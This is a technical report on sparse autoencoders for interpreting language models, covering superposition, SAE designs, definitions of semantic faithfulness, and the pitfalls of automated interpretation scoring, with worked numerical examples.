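# Benchmarking the semantic faithfulness of sparse autoencoder features, and whether sparse autoencoders are useful

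## Sparse autoencoders and the two questions asked of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each internal state of the language model as a short list of active units from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. A person, or more often another language model, then describes each unit in plain words, such as "text in Arabic script". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs.

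### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Researchers mostly collect activations from the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds its result to, or from the neurons inside a layer.

Interpreting the model one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

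The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere, because when one is active, others appear slightly active too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a toy network with two dimensions and five artificial features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a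 pentagon. Sparsity makes this possible because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the assumption that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, on this account, rare features are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

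It is less certain how far this carries over to real language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine an on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. The lowest achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and began decomposing the activations of trained models instead.

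Papers use the word "feature" both for what the model represents and for the units of the SAE. Here, a *true feature* is a variable that the model represents, and a *latent* is one unit of an SAE. It is an open question whether latents match true features, and outside artificial data nobody has a list of true features to check them against.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Let x be an activation with n numbers. The SAE computes

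z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E and the offsets b form the encoder. It produces z, the sparse code, with one entry for each of m latents, where m is usually much larger than n. The function σ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The matrix D and the offsets c form the decoder. Each column of D is the direction that one latent writes, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's entry in z. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make this loss small on average over many tokens:

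L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose weight λ the researcher chooses. In the original design, S(z) is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the entries when they are non-negative. Training could lower this penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to match, so designers typically fix the length of every column at 1. Neither term measures meaning, but researchers hope that an accurate and sparse code will also be one that people can read.

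A small example of the arithmetic uses two dimensions and three latents, say for red, green and blue. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The rows of E equal these directions, the offsets are zero, and σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

For the activation x = (1, 0.2), the product Ex is (1, −0.33, −0.67), so z = (1, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1, 0). The squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 and the loss is 0.14.

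Recovering the features depends on few of them being active together. Suppose red and green are both present at full strength, so that x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the correct value for each colour, because the two directions partly oppose each other. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), and the squared error is 0.25. If all three colours were present at full strength, their directions would cancel to (0, 0), and no method could distinguish that activation from one with no colours present.

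Two numbers summarise an SAE's fit. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1.5 for the two activations in the example. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. In the example it is 1 − 0.29/0.347, or about 16 per cent, and most of the error comes from the token with two colours.

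Real SAEs do better. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All three had an L0 under 300 and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The unexplained part matters a good deal. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, and the model's predictions fell to the level they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also note that even perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 could show no structure at all, because an infinitely large dictionary could assign every possible activation its own latent.

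### Five designs

Most variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive entry and relies on the L1 penalty, which also pulls all activations towards zero. In the first calculation above, lowering the red latent from 1 to 0.95 worsens the reconstruction but reduces the loss from 0.14 to 0.1375. A TopK SAE, the kind Gao and colleagues trained, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a variant that keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, averaging k per token, so one token may use a single latent and another more than 80. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active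 latents instead of the size of their activations.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first few hundred latents, for example, must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first few thousand, and so on. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. One latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names including "Lily", but in a larger SAE on the same model, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" because a new latent had taken over that name. A reader who saw only the strongest examples would still describe the general latent as "female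 words" and miss the exception. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because it penalises two active latents more than one. Nested dictionaries remove much of this incentive by requiring the general latents to work without the specialised ones, though reconstruction is slightly worse.

### From latents to descriptions

Training a sparse autoencoder produces directions and activation values, and verbal descriptions of the latents are added afterwards. The standard method is to collect passages on which a latent is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as an input-based explanation. An output-based explanation lists the vocabulary items that the latent's direction makes most likely as the next token. The two explanations may disagree, because the text that activates a latent can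 differ from the text the latent makes more likely.

A description of a latent is a hypothesis, however it was produced. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) tested each description by having a language model use it to predict how active the latent would be on other text, then correlating the predictions with its actual activations. The paper lists the first five latents of one layer, without selecting them. Among these, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

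Researchers also study concepts and latents with three other tools.

*Probing* tests whether activations carry information about a concept chosen beforehand. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, where the label might be whether the text is positive or negative. An SAE probe takes the SAE's latents as input instead. Gao and colleagues used the simplest form, searching for the single latent that best predicted the label in each of 61 tasks.

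*Ablation* means setting a latent to zero, or to some reference value, and running the rest of the model on the altered activation. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent active on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell more than any other, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete possessives and words like "let's".

*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output. With an SAE, this often means holding one latent at a high value while the model generates text.

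Bricken and colleagues carefully checked whether a latent in a one-layer model represented Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was only 25 per cent where the latent was barely active and rose to 98 per cent at high values. The latent was inactive on some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", where a second latent was active instead. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum after a sequence of counting numbers, the model's continuations changed in line with the latent's description. They chose this latent because a computer can recognise Arabic characters from their codes, and they admit that most latents cannot be checked so easily.

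### A short history

Two papers from autumn 2023, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, established the method on small models. In 2024 the main question was whether it would scale. Work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 showed that it did, at least in the sense that training worked and many latents looked meaningful. Doubts about the value of SAEs became prominent in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported that SAE probes beat simpler baselines on individual datasets but not consistently, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made fundamental SAE research a lower priority after similar results. In 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that, on artificial data with known true features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.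 Work on better designs continued throughout, and the researchers who developed the Matryoshka SAE took their results as a sign that at least some of the faults could be fixed.

### Is it true, and does it help?

These criticisms are of different kinds. A weak SAE probe fails at a task, whereas a dictionary that misses most true features fails as a representation, regardless of its intended use. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish further between recovering the underlying structure, describing latents so that the descriptions predict something, identifying the computation the model really performs, and succeeding at a practical task. They observe that success at one does not imply success at another.

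Two questions cover most of what matters in judging SAEs. The first, semantic faithfulness, is whether the descriptions of an SAE's latents are true of the latents and of the model. The second is whether an SAE helps someone do a job better than the alternatives would.

A latent can have an accurate description and still not be useful. Even if "text in Arabic script" fitted its latent without exception, looking up character codes would be a better way to find Arabic text, and that is how Bricken and colleagues checked the latent. When a concept is known, meaning that the user can name it and label examples in advance, an SAE always competes with a direct method of detecting the concept, usually a linear probe.

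An SAE can also be useful when the descriptions of its latents are false. An SAE probe doesn't use the descriptions, so it can classify well even if every label is wrong. Steering is more misleading, because a successful edit looks like confirmation that the interpretation is right. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample in which an edit along a chosen direction changes the model's answer as intended. The direction combines a part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with a part that drives the output but is normally inactive. The edit works by activating a pathway the model was not using, so its success reveals little about how the model reaches its answers without the edit.

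Researchers cannot answer either question from the usual training measures alone. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran eight kinds of evaluation on more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, scored slightly worse on the standard measures but clearly better at separating concepts.

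When researchers use an SAE to look for concepts nobody thought to label, its usefulness depends directly on whether its feature descriptions are true, because those descriptions are what the search produces. A false description sends the search in the wrong direction, and there is no labelled test set to reveal the mistake.

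## Turning semantic faithfulness into testable claims

"Semantic faithfulness" is not a standard term. Researchers use "faithful" in at least four senses when they describe SAEs, latents and explanations, and evidence of faithfulness in one sense is often not evidence of faithfulness in another.

### What researchers call faithful

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) define an SAE as faithful if its reconstructions preserve the model's predictions. They replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the later layers unchanged, and derive an upper limit on the original model's loss. The limit is the sum of the altered model's loss, the change in loss that reconstruction causes, and a penalty for new text that requires latents missing from an earlier calibration sample. They treat the SAE as informative if the limit is below the loss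 of a predictor that gives every token the same probability. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed this test, though it is an easy one for a language model. The test explicitly excludes the meaning of individual latents, so randomly shuffling their descriptions would not change the result.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, call latents faithful if they reflect the model rather than the text used to train the SAE. They trained SAEs on text that the model generated without a prompt, then repeated the training from a different random start and counted the latents that reappeared. With the language model Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent reappeared, compared with 13 to 22 per cent when they trained on three instruction datasets. But in four of five other models, both datasets of ordinary web text produced more repeatable latents than the model's own text did. Even a latent that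 reappears in every run can have a false description.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses steering to measure faithfulness, as how much more often the model writes about the described concept when researchers rescale the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues set a stricter condition, calling an explanation mechanistically faithful only if it identifies computations that the original model uses.

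### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish mechanistic faithfulness from three other outcomes: *recoverability* (finding the underlying structure, where someone has specified it), *semantic interpretability* (descriptions that make discriminating predictions about a latent's activations or effects) and *behavioural utility* (success at a stated task).

A latent's usefulness can change with the task while its description stays the same. A latent that tracks the language of a text helps a user control the language of the output. The same information interferes with multilingual search, where a query should match documents on meaning, and one search system improves its results by removing it.

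The survey grades evidence by the claim it supports:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is true of the latent | Only selected examples that activate the latent | Correct predictions of activation on unseen positive and negative examples | Success on hard negatives and counterexamples, and against similar latents |
| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision, checks for confounding and leaked data |
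| The latent has a role in the mechanism | Latents active together, or changes in behaviour without proper controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, allowance for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
| The latent gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Baselines with equally careful selection and control, plus robustness, side effects and persistence |

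Hard negatives are texts that resemble the positive examples but do not fit the description. On this scale, the scores Cunningham and colleagues published for their descriptions are moderate evidence, because the team tested each description on other text but not against similar latents.

The table has no row for recoverability, which researchers can measure directly only on artificial data. In an experiment cited in the survey, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of 128 artificial features when it had 20 active latents per input, but only 23.4 per cent when it had 50.

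### A working definition

Semantic faithfulness here means how correctly a latent's description predicts when the latent is active and what it does in the model. This is close to the survey's semantic interpretability, and mechanistic faithfulness is a further claim. This report uses the narrower definition because the description is the part of an SAE that people read and act on, and because the definition can be tested without knowing the model's true features. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, makes a compatible distinction between a feature, which is the activation of a single latent, and a concept, which is expressed as a description in natural language, and semantic faithfulness concerns how well the two fit.

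To make the definition testable, we draw a random token, with its context, from a body of text. Let Aᵢ be the event that latent i is active on the token, meaning its activation is above a chosen threshold, and let C be the event that the description applies to the token. We can then split the definition into four claims.

- *Precision*: the latent is active only where the description applies, so P(C | Aᵢ) is close to 1.
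- *Sensitivity*: the latent is active wherever the description applies, so P(Aᵢ | C) is close to 1.
- *Distinctiveness*: the description fits this latent better than similar ones, so P(Aᵢ and C | Aᵢ or C) is greater than P(Aⱼ and C | Aⱼ or C) for every similar latent j.
- *Effect*: changing the latent changes the model as the description predicts, so E[Y(zᵢ = v) − Y(zᵢ = v₀)] has the predicted sign and roughly the predicted size. Y is some measure of the model's output, and v and v₀ are two values to which the researcher sets the latent.

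Suppose that "Arabic script" applies to 1,000 tokens in a sample, and that a latent is active on 800 of them and on 200 other tokens. Its precision and sensitivity are both 0.8. Distinctiveness uses the overlap between the latent and the description, which is the probability that both apply to a token given that at least one does. Here the overlap is 800 out of 1,200, or 0.67. A second latent covers all non-Latin scripts and is active on 950 of the Arabic tokens and 1,550 others. Its sensitivity is higher, at 0.95, but its overlap is only 950 out of 2,550, or 0.37, so the description belongs to the first latent.

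Precision means little without the base rate P(C), because a description such as "text" is true of every token and so gives any latent perfect precision. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues checked had a precision of 81 per cent, over 600 times the base rate. Precision also depends on the activation threshold. For that latent it was far lower at weak activations than at strong ones, so a researcher could raise it by ignoring weak activations, but this would lower sensitivity. Researchers have to fix the threshold, the body of text and the method of judging whether the description applies before looking at the results.

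FADE is the published method closest to this scheme. It compares activation strengths instead of setting one threshold. Its *clarity* score, which is related to sensitivity, measures how reliably texts that a language model wrote to fit the description activate the latent more strongly than random texts do, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Its *purity* score averages precision over all thresholds. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of 1,000 latents, from an SAE with about 16,000, averaged 0.57 on clarity and 0.69 on purity. FADE has no equivalent of distinctiveness.

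Many descriptions are input-based and include no prediction about the model's output, which complicates the effect claim. Puri and colleagues found that output-based descriptions scored higher than input-based ones on steering (0.29 against 0.21, though another table in the paper gives 0.17 instead of 0.21) and much lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57). A description that has to pass both kinds of test should therefore state both what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output, as in "active on apostrophes, and makes the letter 's' more likely next". If it states only what activates the latent, the evaluator has to assume that the latent promotes whatever it detects, and a failed output test may mean that this assumption is wrong rather than the description.

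### Whether the model relies on the latent

All four claims can hold for a latent that the unmodified model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate their counterexample about successful edits with a model small enough to check by hand. Its activations have three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second would change the output if edited, but it is zero for both inputs, so the difference in outputs comes entirely from the third.

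A latent that reads and writes along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is active on A and inactive on B. Copying its component from A into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and raises the output from 0 to 1, the same output as for A. A description such as "inputs like A" would therefore pass tests of precision, sensitivity and effect. But the edit left the third number at zero, so it produced the right output through a mechanism that the model does not use.

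Conversely, a model may rely on a latent and still give the same answer when a researcher ablates it, because a second pathway carries the same information. *Reliance* is therefore a separate claim about the unmodified model, and it needs its own intervention tests.

### Hard cases

A latent described as "positive sentiment" might be active on nearly all favourable reviews and little else, yet play no part when the model judges whether a review is favourable. The description would pass on precision and sensitivity. If raising the latent also made the model's writing more positive, the description would pass on effect and fail only on reliance. Under the working definition, "positive sentiment" would then be a faithful description of the latent, but it would be false to describe the latent as "the model's judgement that the review is positive".

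A latent that responds to a word can appear to respond to the word's meaning. Suppose a latent is active on the word "happy" and its description is "happiness". Its precision on ordinary text may be high, because people mostly write "happy" when happiness is the subject. The mistake shows up only on text where the latent is active but the description does not apply, such as "happy hour", or where the description applies but the latent is inactive, such as "overjoyed". A random sample contains too few such passages, so the evaluator has to add them. Which passages to add depends on the wording of the description. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent for a grammatical property should respond the same way when the vocabulary changes, but a latent for a word need not. If the description were "the word 'happy'", the latent should be inactive on "overjoyed".

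A vague description can be true whenever its latent is active and still score poorly on clarity. Puri and colleagues found a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" whose description was simply "belt". Whenever the latent is active, the text contains a belt of some kind, so precision is high. But most sentences about belts leave the latent inactive, so the description did poorly on clarity. Larger dictionaries seem to make the problem worse. Average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when they moved from about 16,000 latents to about 65,000, and they suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely than the describing model can express. Measuring distinctiveness also guards against vagueness, because if a dozen latents share the description "punctuation", at most one of them can have the largest overlap with it.

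The last case is a concept spread over several latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tracked the prefix "a" across SAEs of different sizes. With 512 latents, a single latent was active on 88 to 100 per cent of the examples in each of four groups, those beginning "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent still covered every "ah" example but only 24 to 39 per cent of each other group, and three specialised latents covered most of the rest. "Begins with a" is then a precise description of the nearest equivalent, but not a sensitive one. The evaluator can add the exceptions to the description, or can test the four latents as a group that counts as active when any member is. The evaluator has to choose the group in advance, since adding latents can only raise sensitivity. Low sensitivity in one latent does not show that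 the model has lost the concept. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again covered at least 93 per cent of each group.

### If there are no true features

A deeper objection is that a language model may contain no true features for latents to match. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features by standards from several sciences, puts this as "The instrument creates the object". A thermometer measures a temperature that exists without it, but an SAE constructs the features that researchers then study. Two training runs often produce different features. When Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the same web text from different random starts, 54 per cent of the latents matched for GPT-2 and 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Case Study* adds that a label such as "deception" implies that the model has a concept of deception, whereas the evidence shows only that a direction is active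 on text that people call deceptive.

Peng and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from one large dictionary, and that the model's inputs cover the combinations of these directions thoroughly. They then prove that no other dictionary can reproduce all the activations exactly with fewer than K directions per input, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K. They illustrate this with a vocabulary that has a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. The word saves space when both are present, but describing a tree alone takes two words, one for the pair and one for the absence of a sidewalk. If true features exist in this sense, there is a privileged set of them. The proof does not show that such features exist, and Peng and colleagues concede that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt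 the assumption.

They also prove, under further conditions, that an SAE too small to hold all the true features will recover the most common ones first. This would explain why dictionaries differ, and it predicts that they still share a core of features. The tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, a standard decomposition that is not sparse.

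These results make a stable core more plausible, at least in embedding models. They are weaker evidence that the core is a property of the model, because all the SAEs had the same design and might share its biases. The theory also hasn't been tested on the residual stream, which much of the research on SAEs studies. Peng and colleagues call that test a natural next step.

The working definition does not depend on how this dispute ends. Precision and sensitivity compare a latent's activations with a piece of text, and researchers can compute both for any unit, including a single neuron or a random direction. They can also test the effect claim for any direction by changing an activation along it and observing the output. Distinctiveness holds only relative to one dictionary, since a retrained SAE may contain different neighbours and a description that was the best fit before may no longer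 be.

If a model has no variables for latents to match, reliance would be only partly meaningful. An evaluator could ask whether the model's output depends on the variation that naturally occurs along a latent's direction, but not whether the latent is *the* variable the model uses. Recoverability would be meaningless because there would be nothing to recover. An evaluator could still report that a latent labelled "deception" is active on deceptive text and makes such text more likely, without taking a position on whether the model has a concept of deception.

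## Testing a description against text

Precision, sensitivity and distinctiveness all concern when a latent is active, so an evaluator can test them using only text. Most researchers do this by automated interpretation (auto-interp), in which one language model writes a description of a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent is active. The score depends heavily on which texts the researcher tests on, and the usual choice makes descriptions look better than they are.

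### The standard procedure

Bills and colleagues devised auto-interp in 2023 to describe single neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper version for SAEs, and a lot of later work builds on it.

They first ran the language model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. Some latents were active too rarely to test. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent of latents were never active on the sample, and 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times.

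For each latent with enough data, a language model received 40 excerpts that activated the latent. Each excerpt was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after it. The model then wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common.

A judging model then receives the description and a set of new texts. In *detection*, the judge decides whether each text as a whole activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, the researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In *simulation*, an older test that takes more compute, the judge predicts the strength of activation on every token.

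Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 texts that activated the latent and 100 that did not. The auto-interp score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. The median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions.

The same description can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. One latent, mostly active on the word "is", had the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised a marked "is" as such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because the description doesn't specify which sentences containing "is" activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

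### Why balanced test sets flatter descriptions

Half the texts in this procedure activate the latent, whereas in ordinary text very few do. Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 1,000. The judge finds that the description applies to 95 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and to 5 per cent of those on which it is inactive. On a balanced test set, the description scores 95 per cent. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the counts are:

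| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description applies | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Description does not apply | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The description applies to 50,900 tokens, and the latent is active on only 950 of them, or 1.9 per cent. In terms of the working definition, precision is 0.95 and sensitivity is 0.02. In general,

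sensitivity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of tokens on which the latent is active, t is the share of those tokens to which the description applies, and f is the share of the other tokens to which it applies. For a latent this rare, f would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent before sensitivity reached one half. A test with 100 inactive texts cannot measure a rate that low. Even if the judge made no mistakes on them, the true value of f could still be as high as 3 per cent, and sensitivity could still be as low as 0.03.

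Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active on less than 0.1 per cent of their data, so the example is not extreme. Counting whole texts instead of tokens makes the result less severe. If active tokens were scattered at random, about 3 per cent of 32-token texts would contain one, and the latent would be active in 38 per cent of the texts the description picked out. Real activations tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Either way, a single accuracy figure hides the problem. If evaluators publish p, t and f separately, readers can work out the sensitivity themselves.

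### Negatives that could prove a description wrong

Inactive texts chosen at random also make the test too easy. A latent may be active on a word only in certain contexts, and random texts rarely contain the word, so they cannot show that the description left out the context. The latent for "under someone's belt", for example, was described as just "belt". Suppose a test uses 100 sentences containing the expression and 100 random sentences. The description fits all of the first group and almost none of the second, so it scores close to 100 per cent. If the evaluator replaces the random sentences with ones about seat belts, leather belts and the asteroid belt, the description fits every sentence and the score falls to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

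Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, automatically find such hard negatives by searching for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the latent. They argue that existing methods produce descriptions that are too broad and overlook latents with several meanings. Their method writes a description in separate components and refines it over several rounds, exploring alternative revisions as branches of a tree. They report that this produces better descriptions.

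Hard negatives can also come from similar latents. Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate latents whose decoder directions are close to that of the latent under test. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions failed to distinguish a latent from its near neighbours.

Claims about abstract behaviour especially need this kind of testing. Researchers often identify "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on reasoning and on other text. But a latent that responds only to phrases common in reasoning, such as "let us consider", would also be more active on the reasoning text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, give a theoretical argument that training for sparsity can favour such stable cues over the more varied behaviour that accompanies them. They test a latent by inserting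 tokens into text to see whether the tokens alone activate it, and by having a language model search for counterexamples.

The evaluator decides how many hard negatives to include and how hard they are, so accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text. Evaluators need accuracy on ordinary text to measure how often the description misleads in practice, and accuracy on hard negatives to test whether it states the right concept.

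### Weak activations and frequent latents

If researchers write and test a description using only a latent's strongest activations, they may not discover that it fails on weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues therefore drew ten test texts from each tenth of the latent's activation distribution. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were good at ruling out inactive texts but missed many weaker activations.

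Sampling examples across the whole range of activation strengths is clearly right for testing a description, but less clearly right for writing one. For a latent active on "buffer" and related words, a description written from the strongest examples covered things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.74 on detection. A description written from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For a latent active on descriptions of food, however, the broader sample obscured the pattern. It produced a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the description written from the strongest examples scored 0.89.

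Averaging over latents creates a different problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual average counts every latent equally, however often it is active. To show the problem, they imagine an SAE in which most latents each respond to one pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction.

Suppose 9,000 latents respond to word pairs, each is active on 1 token in 10,000, and each has a perfect description that scores 1. Another 1,000 latents are active on half of all tokens and score 0. The ordinary average is 0.9. If sᵢ is a latent's score and fᵢ is the share of tokens on which it is active, the frequency-weighted average is

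Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

which here equals 0.9/500.9, or about 0.002. The denominator is the SAE's L0. The weighted figure therefore describes what a reader would find by picking a token at random and looking up every latent active on it, which in this case would be about 500 latents with useless descriptions and perhaps one with a good description.

Weighting has its own drawback, because rare latents hardly affect the result, and those may matter most to someone searching for an unusual behaviour. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both the weighted and unweighted averages, which is also the best way to see whether a few very frequent latents are responsible for the difference between them.

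### Measuring sensitivity with new texts

A more direct way to measure sensitivity is to count how many texts that fit the concept activate the latent. Such texts are rare in an ordinary sample, so researchers have language models write them. *SAGE* (2025) tests whether new text written from a description reliably activates the latent, and the clarity score in FADE is based on the same idea. If the new texts don't activate the latent, either the description is wrong or the latent responds to only some instances of the concept.

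Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two causes by leaving the description out. For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar texts, and recorded the share of these that activated the latent. When they added machine-written descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

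They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with auto-interp scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, one with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3 per cent of the time, so some of the 82 low scores could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest.

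The generated texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it.

The results probably make SAEs look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had too few examples or that no longer activated on shortened versions of the original texts. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the latents in the million-latent SAEs and, they acknowledge, may have favoured simpler latents. Across seven types of SAE, average sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased.

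An evaluator can learn more by generating some texts from the description and others from the examples. If only the texts written from the examples activate the latent, the description is at fault. If neither set does, the latent covers only part of the concept, and rewording the description will help only if the new wording states the exceptions.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, identify a larger k, the number of latents that a TopK SAE keeps on each token, as one reason why a latent can become inactive when text is paraphrased. They measured sensitivity by testing whether latents stayed active on paraphrases. For latents active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the data, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. Latents active on at least half the data remained much more stable.

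Much of the loss occurs when other latents displace those just above the cutoff. Suppose k is 2, so only the two highest-scoring latents are active, and three latents score 3.0, 1.10 and 1.08. If a paraphrase raises the third score to 1.12, the second latent becomes inactive even though its score is unchanged. Increasing k puts more latents close to the cutoff. Latents nearest the cutoff became inactive in 94.1 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it.

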